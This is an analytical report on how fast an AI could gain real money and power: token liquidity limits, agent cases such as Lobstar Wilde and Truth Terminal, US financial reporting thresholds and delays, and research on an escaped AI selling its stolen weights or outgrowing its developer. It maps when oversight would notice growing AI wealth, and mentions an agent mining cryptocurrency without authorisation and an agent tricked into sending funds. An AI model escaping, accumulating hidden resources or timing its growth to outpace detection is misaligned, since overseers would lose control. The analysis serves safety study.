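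## How much of a token fortune can be turned into money?

A large holder of a digital token can usually turn only part of the holding's quoted value into money, sometimes less than a tenth. News reports about token fortunes tend not to reflect this because they use market capitalization, which is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence. If one billion tokens exist and someone has just paid one cent for one, the market capitalization is $10 million, even if nobody else wants to buy any.

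Investors value listed companies in the same way, and a founder who sold all their shares at once would also get less than the quoted price. But a share is a claim on profits, so a low enough price attracts buyers who want those profits. Many tokens never pay their holders anything, so their price can fall almost to zero without attracting such buyers.

### How a pool of tokens and money sets the price

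Most new tokens trade through an automated market maker, a program on a blockchain that holds a pool of tokens and money and trades with anyone. The money is usually another cryptocurrency, valued here in dollars. In the standard design, the number of tokens in the pool multiplied by the number of dollars stays constant. If the pool holds x tokens and y dollars, the price per token for a very small purchase is y/x dollars.

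Suppose someone sells D tokens to the pool. It now holds x + D tokens, so it must hold xy/(x + D) dollars to keep the product the same. Ignoring fees, the seller receives the difference:

y − xy/(x + D) = yD/(x + D)

Someone who sells D tokens into a pool of x tokens and y dollars can never get more than y dollars, because they receive D/(x + D) of the dollars and that fraction is always less than one. They receive x/(x + D) of the quoted value of their tokens, so the larger the holding is relative to the pool, the smaller the fraction they get.

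A pool of 50 million tokens and $500,000 gives a price of one cent per token. At that price, 500 million tokens are worth $5 million, but someone selling them all into the pool would get only about $455,000, or 9 per cent.

| Tokens sold | Quoted value | Money received | Share of quoted value | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $50,000 | $45,000 | 91% | 0.83 cents |
| 50 million | $500,000 | $250,000 | 50% | 0.25 cents |
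| 500 million | $5 million | $455,000 | 9% | 0.008 cents |
| 5 billion | $50 million | $495,000 | 1% | 0.0001 cents |

Splitting the sale into smaller orders brings in the same total if nobody else trades in between. Waiting helps only if new buyers add money to the pool. Large orders also move prices on a stock exchange, but the seller there isn't selling into a single pool with a fixed amount of money.

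The same rule makes paper wealth cheap to create. If buyers spend $500,000 in this pool, they double its dollars and halve its tokens, so the price quadruples to four cents. With a supply of one billion tokens, market capitalization rises from $10 million to $40 million, a gain of $60 in paper wealth for each dollar spent.

An AI could become a billionaire on paper within minutes. It could create a billion tokens and put 1,000 of them into a pool with $1,000 of its own money. The price would be $1 and the market capitalization $1 billion. If the AI then sold all its other tokens, it would get back slightly less than the $1,000 it had put in. So a token's market capitalization is almost useless as a measure of how fast an AI is getting rich, unless we also know how much money buyers have put into the pool.

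### Lobstar Wilde's accidental gift

In February 2026, an AI agent gave a stranger tokens with a quoted value of at least $250,000, which he sold for about $40,000. The agent, Lobstar Wilde, belonged to Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee. Pash had given it $50,000 in SOL, the Solana blockchain's cryptocurrency, and told it to turn this into $1 million. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, strangers then created a token called LOBSTAR and gave the agent 5 per cent of the supply.

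A user of the social network X asked the agent for 4 SOL, about $300, to treat his uncle's tetanus. It sent him its entire holding of about 52 million LOBSTAR. Pash explained that a crash had wiped the agent's memory of how many tokens it held. The agent then bought a small amount to give away, saw 52 million in its wallet, and assumed it had just bought them all.

Reported values for the gift range from $250,000 to about $450,000. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA envoie (in)volontairement plus de 440 000 dollars en cryptomonnaies* puts it at $250,000 when the agent sent the tokens and over $440,000 after their price rose. The recipient's $40,000 was 16 per cent of the lower figure and 9 per cent of the higher one.

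SolanaFloor reports that he sold the "full stack" within about fifteen minutes, but Cryptoast reports that he sold only some of it. MEXC's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde may have "gifted" $250,000* (2026), which relays a report by the news site The Block, attributes the low proceeds to a lack of liquidity, meaning too little money was available to buy the tokens.

The formula gives some support to Cryptoast's version. CryptoRank's *Solana AI agent ‘Lobstar’ gives away meme tokens after social media request* puts the pool's liquidity at $300,000. Trading sites usually count both the tokens and the money in a pool, so this one probably held about $150,000 in money. At the price that made the gift worth $250,000, selling all 52 million tokens would have brought in about $94,000, and selling just over a fifth of them would have raised $40,000. But the pool may have been smaller at that moment,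 or bots that noticed the transfer may have sold LOBSTAR before the recipient did.

He may have kept only a few thousand dollars. According to MEXC's *SOL AI bot misfires, sends $250k LOBSTAR, holder nets ~$6k* (2026), he put much of the money into a new token named after him, which lost its value within minutes.

Marino and Juels mention another agent, AIxbt, that an attacker tricked into sending $100,000 worth of ether. Ether is one of the most heavily traded cryptocurrencies, so the attacker could have sold it for close to its quoted value. AIxbt therefore probably lost more real money than Lobstar Wilde, although its reported loss was much smaller.

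The accident also attracted buyers. Within 24 hours, LOBSTAR had a market capitalization of about $13 million, and people had traded some $42 million of it. The agent received a share of the trading fees, and SolanaFloor reports that its wallet was worth more than $300,000 by the end of the weekend, six times its original budget. That figure may again include tokens it couldn't have sold at the quoted price. CryptoRank says the agent may have staged the mistake to promote its token, and notes suspicions that its human creators were scripting its actions.

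### Truth Terminal and GOAT

Truth Terminal is the best-known example of an AI with a large token fortune. Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher from New Zealand, created it in 2024 by training an open model, Llama 70b, on his conversations with Claude Opus. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, reports that it could post freely on X, except that Ayrey filtered out racism and chose which posts it replied to. It often posted about a made-up religion based on a vulgar internet meme.

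The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent Truth Terminal $50,000 in bitcoin that July. In October, crypto traders launched Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), a token named after the religion, and Truth Terminal promoted it. According to Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), a user persuaded the model to set up a Solana wallet, and others quickly sent tokens to it. By 15 October the wallet held 1.93 million GOAT, worth about $635,000 at the latest price.

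GOAT's market capitalization passed $300 million six days after its launch and $800 million within two weeks. But Truth Terminal held only about 0.2 per cent of the supply, so its holding was worth roughly $1.5 million at the later price. The price was also fragile. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* reports that the price fell nearly 60 per cent on 21 October after Truth Terminal misspelled a word, then recovered most of the loss.

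Admirers and promoters sent the wallet other tokens too. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* counted more than 300 kinds, most with no real value, and compared the wallet to a billboard. Anyone promoting a token could send some to the famous wallet, and people following it would see the token's name.

At their peak, wallets linked to Truth Terminal and Ayrey were together worth up to $66 million, according to *AI bot becomes crypto millionaire and demands to be recognized as human*. GOAT was probably a small part of this. Ayrey held 1.25 million GOAT, and at a market capitalization of $800 million, his holding and Truth Terminal's were together worth about $2.5 million.

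A more important holding was FARTCOIN, another memecoin that people had donated. Truth Terminal was its largest holder, which made the tokens hard to sell on the open market. CryptoRank reports that Ayrey sold 15 million of them in a private deal to avoid crashing the price, and moved over $7.4 million worth to a new address. A private sale can raise more than selling into a small pool, but the buyer will normally want a discount because the tokens will be hard to resell.

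Ayrey made these decisions, and Truth Terminal couldn't have spent the money without him. He told The Defiant that he controlled the wallet and planned to transfer it to a legal entity. A later article, *Truth Terminal*, instead describes a wallet that required approval from both Ayrey and a council for withdrawals. In 2025, Ayrey registered a non-profit, Truth Collective, to manage the assets.

MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet* claims that the AI Truth Terminal earned $66 million and can't spend a cent of it. That is an exaggeration, since the same article reports that Truth Terminal paid Ayrey $1,000 for access to an image generator. It also says the model nearly lost Andreessen's gift by making up a bitcoin address, and Ayrey had to create a real one and correct the post.

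Truth Terminal needed luck as well as help. Lazar notes that traders had earlier launched a token in honour of another AI account, Fi, but the token didn't take off. Creating a token costs little, so an AI could try many times. But Truth Terminal's fortune came from gifts and sudden popularity, which it had no reliable way to repeat.

### How some people have cashed out

Early buyers of a popular token can sometimes make a lot of real money quickly. Traders using a small group of anonymous wallets made about $100 million from a memecoin that Melania Trump announced in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025). They sold 81 per cent of their coins within 12 hours of the public sale. They had bought $681,000 worth through one wallet 64 seconds before the coin became public. By May the price had fallen 98 per cent from its peak of $13.73.

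This is consistent with the pool formula, because huge numbers of buyers were adding money while the early holders sold. An AI starting with $1,000 could make $100 million this way only if it bought before the public could and the token had a sponsor about as famous as the president's wife.

Issuers can also earn money without selling their tokens, by taking a fee on every trade. Donald Trump's memecoin brought in about $100 million in trading fees for the Trump Organization and its partners in less than three weeks, according to Fortune (2025). Over the same period, more than 813,000 wallets lost a total of about $2 billion, and the price fell from a peak of $75 to about $16. Fees depend on trading volume, so they can keep coming in while the price falls. But with a 1 per cent fee, an issuer needs $100 million of trading to earn $1 million.

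People who aren't famous usually get much less. The Block's *Kid launches memecoin via Pump.fun and sells early* describes a child who created a memecoin and sold their tokens for tens of thousands of dollars, then did the same with two more. Other traders later pushed the first coin's market capitalization above $100 million, which would in theory have made the child's tokens worth over $2.5 million. But The Block points out that the price might never have risen so far if the child hadn't sold, because the sale attracted the attention that drove it up.

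A patient holder can turn a much larger fortune into money if demand for the token lasts. Jed McCaleb, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, received nine billion of its XRP tokens in 2012. In 2014 he agreed with Ripple to sell them gradually, and he sold the last in 2022, according to U.Today's *Crypto Was Just Beginning*. He sold an average of about three million tokens a day over those eight years. Forbes estimates his cryptocurrency fortune at $3.9 billion, and he is committing $1 billion to building AI, so he can spend a lot of it.

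McCaleb's case shows that a token fortune can be turned into billions of dollars. But selling took eight years, and XRP had to keep attracting buyers throughout. An AI with a memecoin that people forget within weeks couldn't sell this slowly.

### Borrowing against tokens

A holder who can't sell without crashing the price might instead borrow money against the tokens, which doesn't push the price down. If the holder doesn't repay the loan, the lender keeps the tokens.

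But a careful lender won't lend more than it could recover by selling the collateral, so borrowing runs into the same limit as selling. Suppose a lender offers a fraction L of the tokens' quoted value. Selling them would recover x/(x + D) of that value, so the loan is safe only if

L ≤ x/(x + D)

The largest safe loan is therefore (1 − L)y. With $500,000 in the pool, a lender that offers half the quoted value (L = 0.5) can safely lend $250,000 against 50 million tokens, and one that offers a tenth (L = 0.1) can safely lend $450,000 against 450 million tokens. Whatever the value of L, the safe loan can't exceed the $500,000 in the pool.

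A careless lender that looked only at the latest price might lend $2.5 million against the 500 million tokens "worth" $5 million. The borrower could then abandon the tokens and keep the loan, which is 5.5 times what selling them would have raised. The lender would recover about $455,000 from selling the tokens and lose the other $2 million. Blockchain lending programs are designed to prevent this by accepting only certain tokens and limiting how much anyone can borrow against them.

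The collapse of FTX in 2022 showed how much real money someone can control by using tokens as collateral, and how suddenly that collateral can fail. Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX in 2019, and within three years it was one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges. It issued a token called FTT, which gave holders discounts on trading fees. Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, held a large amount of FTT and used it as collateral for loans.

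FTT was dangerous collateral because it would lose its value if FTX got into trouble, just when lenders needed to sell it. In November 2022, news reports revealed how much of Alameda's wealth was in FTT, and the rival exchange Binance announced that it would sell its own holding. The price collapsed, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX went bankrupt within days.

FTX couldn't pay its customers because it had fraudulently used billions of dollars of their money for risky bets (Dellinger, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried Says AI Has 25% Chance of Ending Humanity*). Bankman-Fried is serving 25 years in prison and has to forfeit $11 billion. His shares in FTX became worthless along with the token.

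Paper wealth helped Bankman-Fried get control of real money, which is the best evidence that a token fortune can be useful even if nobody could sell it. This worked as long as lenders and customers trusted him and didn't all ask for their money at once. An AI that had already spent a loan on computing might not care if its tokens later became worthless. But Bankman-Fried could borrow that much because he had a large exchange and a public reputation, and an unknown AI with a newly created token would have neither.

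### Paying people in tokens

An AI could also pay people directly in tokens, without selling them or borrowing against them. Lobstar Wilde did this on a small scale. It asked its followers to write poems or visit landmarks, and sent roughly $500 worth of LOBSTAR to those who proved they had done it. Marino and Juels count the ability to attract human collaborators among the dangers of giving agents cryptocurrency.

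If the people it pays all sell their tokens to the example pool at once, they can't get more than $500,000 between them, whatever the tokens' quoted value was when they did the work. Those who sell first get most of the money. Workers who understand this will ask for more tokens or a different currency, while those who expect the price to rise may accept tokens and keep them. An AI could therefore buy more than $500,000 worth of work with the token, but only while enough people expected its price to rise.

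Suppliers of computing power are unlikely to accept an AI's tokens as payment, because they have bills to pay. Some take cryptocurrency, but they would normally want a stablecoin or a heavily traded currency such as bitcoin. To rent a large number of chips, an AI would first have to exchange its tokens for one of these, and would receive only what it could get from the liquidity pool or a private buyer.

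## At what size does growing wealth become visible?

In the United States, a suspicious payment of a few thousand dollars is enough to produce an official record, but investment managers don't have to publish their holdings until they control $100 million in listed shares. An AI growing from $1,000 to $1 billion would reach $100 million after 16.6 of its 19.9 doublings. Others might notice it much earlier, because brokers know what their customers trade and anyone can look up the balance of a wallet on a public blockchain.

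### The main US thresholds

Each rule in the table depends on what someone does with their money, not on their total wealth, so two actors can become visible at very different levels of wealth.

| Rule | What triggers it | Doublings from $1,000 | Who files, and with whom | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity report | suspicious transactions, typically of $5,000 or more | 2.3 | bank, with FinCEN | no |
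| Currency transaction report | more than $10,000 in cash in a day | 3.3 | bank, with FinCEN | no |
| Large-trader registration | trades worth $20 million in a day or $200 million in a month | about 12 for a very active trader | trader, with the SEC | no |
| Stake disclosure | more than 5% of a listed company's shares | 10 if the company is worth $20 million, 15.6 if $1 billion | shareholder, with the SEC | yes |
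| Quarterly holdings report | $100 million in listed shares | 16.6 | manager, with the SEC | yes |
| Merger notification | a purchase that brings a holding above $133.9 million | 17.0 | both companies, with the competition authorities | no |
| Private-fund report | $150 million in private funds | 17.2 | fund adviser, with the SEC | no |

FinCEN is the US Treasury's financial crime unit, and the SEC (Securities and Exchange Commission) regulates financial markets.

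The $10,000 rule covers only physical cash. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by Congress's auditors at the GAO, explains that each report gives the name, address and taxpayer number of the person handling the money. An AI can't carry banknotes, so the report would name a human helper. For electronic payments, the suspicious activity report matters more. A bank files one because something about the transaction looks wrong, not just because it is large.

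Large-trader registration depends on how much someone trades, not on how much they own. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Large Trader Reporting* (2017), traders have to add their purchases and sales together. The AI in the earlier stock example bought $6.25 million of shares every day. If it also sold them every day, it would reach the $200 million monthly level after 16 trading days, with a profit of only about $167,000. A trader who buys and sells the full value of an account of about $4.8 million every day also reaches that level.

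The registration is confidential, but Firstrade's *Large Trader Reporting Requirement* notes that the SEC assigns each large trader a number, which the trader must give to its brokers. Brokers must also keep the name, address and tax number of any large trader who hasn't registered.

Stakes above 5 per cent become public, but the sum needed to reach that level varies widely with the company's size. At Anthropic's first-day closing value of $1.8 trillion, 5 per cent would have cost $90 billion. An AI with $1 billion could pass 5 per cent only in companies worth less than $20 billion.

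A merger notification is the only report in the table that the parties must file before they act. According to Skadden's *FTC Announces 2026 HSR Notification Thresholds and Filing Fees* (2026), the parties must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then wait before completing the deal. Lewis Rice's *FTC Increases HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees for 2026* gives the normal wait as 30 days. The agencies mainly want to know whether the deal would harm competition, not whether an AI is behind the buyer.

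All of these reports name people and companies. For the quarterly holdings report, the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* defines a "person" as a human being, a company or a government body. If an AI traded through a company, the public would learn the company's name and shareholdings from the report, but not who made the decisions.

### Adding up holdings under common control

Many of the rules treat everything one person controls as a single holding. A bank must add together a customer's cash transactions from the same day, even across different accounts and branches, according to the US tax agency (IRS, 2026). Banks must also report transactions that appear designed to avoid a cash report, according to GAO.

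The large-trader rule counts trades that a trader makes through other people or companies it controls, according to Mondaq's *SEC Release Adopts New Rule 13h-1 and Form 13H Large Trader Reporting*. The official text of the quarterly disclosure rule, eCFR's *Reporting by institutional investment managers of information with respect to accounts*, has a similar provision. The merger threshold applies to the buyer's total holding after the deal, so earlier purchases count, according to Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026).

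So if a thousand copies of an AI traded through one company, their trades would count together. The 5 per cent rule can also treat several shareholders as a group, and the SEC (2023) has issued guidance on when it does. People who held shares for the same AI and followed its instructions would probably count as a group.

### How often does a record make somebody look?

Banks filed about 21.5 million cash reports in 2025, or roughly 59,000 a day, according to a letter to FinCEN from the House Financial Services Committee (2026). GAO found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's own system to look at only about 5.4 per cent of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. If every report had the same chance of being looked at, banks would have to file 13 on one person before it was more likely than not that an agency had looked at any of them.

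Banks also filed about 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in 2025. The committee cites an estimate that 4 per cent of such reports lead to follow-up inquiries, but the estimate comes from a banking industry study published in 2018.

In practice, the chances of being noticed are far from equal, because investigators search for people they already suspect. IRS investigators searched bank reports in 94 per cent of their criminal cases in the 2025 fiscal year, but only 11.7 per cent of investigations began with one. That second figure is hard to reconcile with the claim by Guy Ficco, the agency's head of criminal investigation, that the data is "often the first signal that something isn't right".

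The reports seem to be much more useful for tracing money than for starting investigations. They can be useful even when the sums are small. In nearly half of the investigations the IRS opened, the main suspect had a cash report for less than $20,000. But these figures cover only cases the agency opened, so they don't show how many suspects it missed.

A bank could therefore hold evidence of an AI's growing wealth from the third or fourth doubling onwards without anyone acting on it. If something else drew attention to the AI's helpers, investigators could use the old reports to trace the money. This would help most against an AI that was still years from its goal.

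Lawmakers want fewer reports, and a Senate bill would raise the cash threshold from $10,000 to $30,000 (ABA Banking Journal, *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds*, 2025). FinCEN's director said in July 2026 that Treasury officials might raise it themselves (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). Raising it to $30,000 would make little difference to how early an AI's money became visible. Growing from $10,000 to $30,000 takes 1.6 doublings, or about seven weeks for an AI that doubles its money every month.

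A proposal from the SEC (2026) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission would matter more. It would raise the threshold for the confidential private-fund report from $150 million to $1 billion, an increase of 2.7 doublings. Almost half of the advisers who now file would no longer have to, but the reports would still cover over 90 per cent of private-fund assets.

Public reports are more likely to be read. HoldingsIntel's *13F Filings* describes the quarterly reports as the main public source on what hedge funds and other large investors own, and HoldingsIntel is one of the companies selling services based on them. A new investor with $100 million of shares would be one of many in the data, but a new investor whose holdings grew tenfold within a year would probably attract the attention of journalists and rival investors.

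### Reporting delays and doubling times

A report that arrives 45 days late hardly matters when a fortune takes years to double, but it matters a great deal when the fortune doubles every month. If a report arrives after a delay d and money doubles in a time T, the money has meanwhile grown by a factor of

2^(d/T)

The holdings report has the longest delay. A manager has to file it after reaching $100 million on the last trading day of any month, but the first report isn't due until 45 days after the end of that calendar year. The delay therefore ranges from 45 days, if the manager first reaches $100 million at the end of December, to more than a year, if it happens at the end of January.

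| Report | Delay | Growth if money doubles monthly | Growth if money doubles every three months | Growth at 66% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake above 5% | 5 business days | 1.2-fold | 1.05-fold | 1.01-fold |
| Large-trader registration | normally 10 days | 1.3-fold | 1.08-fold | 1.01-fold |
| First holdings report, $100 million reached in December | 45 days | 2.8-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.06-fold |
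| First holdings report, $100 million reached in January | 12.5 months | over 5,000-fold | 18-fold | 1.7-fold |

The 5,000-fold figure is only theoretical, since it would turn $100 million into more than $500 billion, far more than any known trading strategy could handle. But an AI that kept doubling its money every month would go from $100 million to $1 billion in just 3.3 months. It would have $1 billion before its first report was due, unless it reached $100 million in November or December.

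Later reports also come 45 days after each quarter ends. Just before a new one appears, the latest public figures are about four and a half months old. A fortune that doubles every month grows about 22-fold in that time, and one that doubles every three months nearly triples.

The 5 per cent rule is much faster. In 2023 the SEC cut the disclosure deadline from ten days to five business days for investors who want to influence a company. They must also report any material change within two business days, and eCFR's *Filing of amendments to Schedules 13D or 13G* counts buying or selling 1 per cent of the shares as material. An AI on course to reach $1 billion in three months would still almost triple its money before the first disclosure was due.

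The same rules would work reasonably well for an AI that took ten years. Its money would double every six months and take 20 months to grow from $100 million to $1 billion. If it held that money in listed shares, between three and seven quarterly reports would come out before it reached $1 billion, depending on when in the year it reached $100 million.

### What brokers and other traders can notice

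No rule is needed for a broker to notice a customer who keeps winning. In fact, there is a simple relationship between how much an investor's fortune has grown and how hard it is to explain by luck. After t years, an investor with a Sharpe ratio of S has an average return about S√t standard errors above zero. If the investor borrows enough to maximize growth, the fortune grows at a rate of S²/2 above interest. Ignoring interest, the record is therefore z standard errors above zero after

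z² / (2 ln 2)

doublings, whether these take months or decades.

An account's returns reach two standard errors above chance after 2.9 doublings. For a broker with a million customers, that is weak evidence of skill, because about 23,000 of them would do as well by luck if none had any skill. Reaching four standard errors takes 11.5 doublings, and only about 30 in a million unskilled customers would do as well. An AI that started with $1,000 would have about $3 million by then, far below the $100 million at which public disclosure begins. The formula assumes steady skill and returns that follow a bell curve, but real returns have more extreme gains and losses.

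A broker who noticed such a customer might conclude that the customer was just good at trading. Other traders could see that large orders had moved the price, but stock exchanges don't tell them who placed an order.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund shows how quickly a very successful investor can become well known. Within just over two years of its launch, newspapers were explaining why Wall Street was watching him. But he also had to attract investors and wrote letters about his ideas, so an AI that traded only its own money would probably get less attention.

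### Blockchains

A public blockchain has no reporting threshold or delay, because anyone can look up a wallet's balance and past transactions. Finding out who owns the wallet is harder. The Financial Times, for example, identified the wallets that had made about $100 million from Melania Trump's memecoin, but the traders behind them remained anonymous.

People usually watch a wallet because they already have a reason to. Analysts at Arkham described Truth Terminal's GOAT holding when it was worth only about $635,000, or roughly nine doublings from $1,000. People were watching it because the AI was famous.

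Exchanges can connect a wallet to a name when its owner swaps tokens for ordinary money, and under an international standard, crypto businesses should identify the sender and recipient of transfers. A US plan would have gone further by making banks report and verify certain large transfers of digital currency, but FinCEN withdrew it in October 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Crossing Borders With Cash?*, an automated summary of government notices.

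### Suppliers of computing power

An AI that spends its money on computing power has to order it from a supplier. Renting 38 H100 chips for a year costs about a million dollars and is an ordinary order for a start-up. A supplier would have to plan for an order a hundred or a thousand times as large, especially when chips are scarce. Cloud providers noticed Anthropic's demand, because the company at times wanted more computing power than they were willing to supply.

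A supplier's managers probably start to discuss who a customer is and whether it can pay when an order reaches somewhere between $1 million and $100 million. Nobody seems to have measured this threshold, and it must vary with the size of the supplier and the state of the market. A cloud provider would also have an obvious innocent explanation for a sudden large order, since many AI companies are growing very fast.

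Unauthorised use can stand out at a much smaller scale. Alibaba researchers caught their agent mining cryptocurrency while they were still developing the agent. They owned the system and had given it other work, so any mining was suspicious. A cloud provider usually doesn't know what a paying customer's chips are supposed to be doing.

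## What have researchers estimated?

Few researchers have estimated how fast an AI could grow rich on its own. The clearest published estimate, based on an analogy with a hedge fund, is that an escaped AI might need 13 years to catch up with a trillion-dollar developer. Researchers who expect an AI to get rich much faster usually give no growth rate. None of them traces an AI's growth from a few thousand dollars to billions while accounting for both market saturation and people trying to stop it.

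### Catching up with a trillion-dollar developer

In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, Xu and Shulman (2021) imagine that a company, Alpha, spends a trillion dollars training an AI, Alice. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) Alice then copies itself onto the internet. The escaped copy avoids the "alignment tax", which is Alpha's extra cost of keeping its own copies safe and obedient. But Alpha has 100 to 1,000,000 times as many resources, so the tax would have to be very large for the escaped copy to gain much of the world's wealth.

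They compare Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, a ten-thousandth of the fund's money, and grows faster than the fund by breaking the rules. If the employee's money grows by a factor a each year and the fund's by a factor b, the time needed to close a gap of G is

T = ln G / ln(a/b)

Xu and Shulman assume that the employee has twice the fund's yearly growth. If a/b is 2, the employee's position relative to the fund doubles every year, which gives their answer of 13 years.

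A commenter called Hoagy pointed out that "twice the growth" could also mean returns of 10 per cent a year against the fund's 5 per cent. He calculated that the employee would then need 189 years. The exact ratio, 1.10/1.05, gives 198 years. The table applies the formula to both readings and to some growth rates of real funds and companies.

| Escaped AI's growth | Developer's growth | Time to close a 100-fold gap | 10,000-fold gap | 1,000,000-fold gap |
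|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 5% a year | 99 years | 198 years | 297 years |
| 63% a year (Medallion's compound rate) | 5% a year | 10 years | 21 years | 31 years |
| 110% a year | 5% a year | 6.6 years | 13 years | 20 years |
| doubles every three months | fivefold a year | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years |
| doubles every three months | 5% a year | 1.7 years | 3.4 years | 5 years |

The time an AI would need to catch up with a developer depends as much on the developer's growth as on the AI's. Anthropic's spending grew about fivefold in the year to mid-2026. An AI would need more than twice as long to catch up with a developer growing that fast as with one that grew by 5 per cent.

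Thirteen years is optimistic in one respect, because if the fund earns 5 per cent a year, the employee has to earn 110 per cent, far more than Medallion, and keep doing so with a much larger sum. After about six years the employee would have $10 billion, roughly the size at which Medallion stopped growing. Alice would also have trouble finding legal business that Alpha couldn't do just as well, since both run the same model.

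But catching up with a trillion-dollar company is much harder than becoming rich. The same employee would have $1 billion after about three years.

### Selling the AI's own weights

Xu and Shulman think comparing bank balances leaves out most of the value the employee takes away. An employee who knows the fund's secret trading strategies might leave with knowledge worth closer to 10 per cent of the fund's wealth than 0.01 per cent, because other funds would pay for it. The gap would then be tenfold instead of 10,000-fold, and at the same relative growth rate it would close in 3.3 years.

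Alice's equivalent of the strategies is its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, so Alice could sell them to a rival company, Beta. To estimate the price, Xu and Shulman assume that a monopoly on the model is worth one to three times its training cost, that competition between Alpha and Beta halves the available profit, and that Beta gets 10 to 50 per cent of the market. The lowest and highest values are

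$1 trillion × ½ × 10% = $50 billion

$3 trillion × ½ × 50% = $750 billion

They put the top of the range at $1.5 trillion, twice what these assumptions give.

The assumption about competition drew the most direct criticism. Ben Pace doubted that two sellers would keep half of a monopoly's profit, because each can undercut the other until the price reaches the cost of production. Xu replied that he wasn't sure either, and that he had looked briefly for data but found none.

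Economic theory allows for both outcomes. In the Cournot model, two equal sellers together keep 89 per cent of the monopoly profit, so Beta's half would be worth $444 billion to $1.3 trillion. If they compete on price, the profit almost disappears, and Beta would pay very little for the weights. A shortage of chips would bring the result closer to the Cournot model, since a seller that can't serve more customers gains nothing by cutting its price.

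Alice could also sell the weights more than once, but each sale would make the others worth less. If every buyer paid all the profit it expected under the Cournot model, Alice would earn the most by selling to two buyers, who would together pay half the monopoly profit. A third buyer would slightly reduce the total.

The trillion-dollar training cost is hypothetical; Anthropic's entire operating costs in the first half of 2026 were $17 billion. The estimated sale price is 5 to 75 per cent of the training cost, so a model that cost $1 billion to train would sell for $50 million to $750 million. A sale at that price would let an AI with $1,000 skip 15.6 to 19.5 of the 19.9 doublings it needs to reach $1 billion.

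Xu and Shulman expect training costs to rise because investors will anticipate the profits. They quote an argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. If a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, another company could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that could transform the world but not take it over, and earned enormous profits in those six months. Investors would therefore bid up the price of chips and researchers until training a powerful model returned perhaps three times its cost rather than thirty. On this view, the most capable AI would be among the most expensive things ever built, and its weights would be worth a small to moderate share of the world economy.

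Even if the weights were worth that much, Alice might not be able to collect the money. The $131.7 billion that Anthropic held in June 2026 would cover the lowest price but less than a fifth of $750 billion. A buyer would have to pay the rest in instalments, and once it had the weights it could stop paying, because Alice couldn't sue. Beta would also be buying stolen property from an AI known to have escaped. Xu and Shulman mention legal enforcement and distrust, but only as reasons Beta might win a smaller share of the market.

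Alice might make the buyer pay by refusing to work otherwise. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, argues that Alice controls its intellectual property because it decides what its weights do. But a buyer who understood this would offer less, since Alice might turn against them, or would try to retrain Alice.

Rivals also catch up, as they did with Claude Fable 5 within about four months, so an AI that spent a year negotiating might have little to sell that its rivals didn't also offer.

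### Does money measure power?

Other replies to Xu and Shulman reject the comparison of resources. Donald Hobson objects that it assumes actors can increase their resources only slowly, by reinvesting, and that weaker actors can't sabotage or steal them. An AI might divert money that still officially belongs to someone else. It might also take over through an invention that required only insight and ordinary laboratory equipment, in which case Alpha's trillion dollars would be no protection.

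Kokotajlo compares Alice to the conquistadors Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, who defeated much larger powers with few men. He thinks three such conquerors from one small region in one generation are too many to explain by luck. But many other expeditions of the period failed, so these three are the successes from a larger number of attempts.

He also argues that the copies of Alice still inside Alpha might refuse to cooperate or quietly undermine its plans, so money alone might not make them work for the company. Alpha has to obey laws that the escaped copy can ignore, although Alpha could ask the government to use force. And the escaped copy might not need to catch up if it could damage Alpha instead, for example by making its safety work much more expensive.

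These objections suggest that an AI might win without a trillion dollars. That makes the time it takes to turn $100 million into a trillion less important, but doesn't change it. Neither Hobson nor Kokotajlo estimates how fast an AI could gain power by other means, so their replies give no figure to compare with the 13 years.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, counted workers instead of dollars in a 2022 essay on his blog. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he estimates how many copies of a human-level AI its developer could run on the computers that trained it. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run a single copy for

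10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

which is about 317 million years. Equivalently, it could run roughly 300 million copies for one year, about 6 per cent as many workers as there are people of working age in the world.

Karnofsky bases these numbers on a report by Ajeya Cotra, adjusted to assume that human-level AI arrives in about 2036. He says the report's central assumptions would give even more copies. The copies could earn money as engineers, scientists or traders and spend it on more hardware, and their population could quickly reach billions. He doesn't give a wage, a hardware cost or a growth rate, so "quickly" could mean months or years.

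A newcomer could not come close to affording this much computing at present prices. An H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 300 million copies would occupy some 32 million H100s for a year. That is about twice what chipmakers had delivered in total by late 2025, and renting them at $3 an hour would cost roughly $830 billion. Only the developer, or an AI that had taken over the developer's computers, would start with this much computing.

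The copies would also need customers. If 300 million of them worked round the clock and each earned $5 an hour, together they would earn $13 trillion a year, around a tenth of the world's output. Long before they reached that total, they would have to lower their prices or find new kinds of work.

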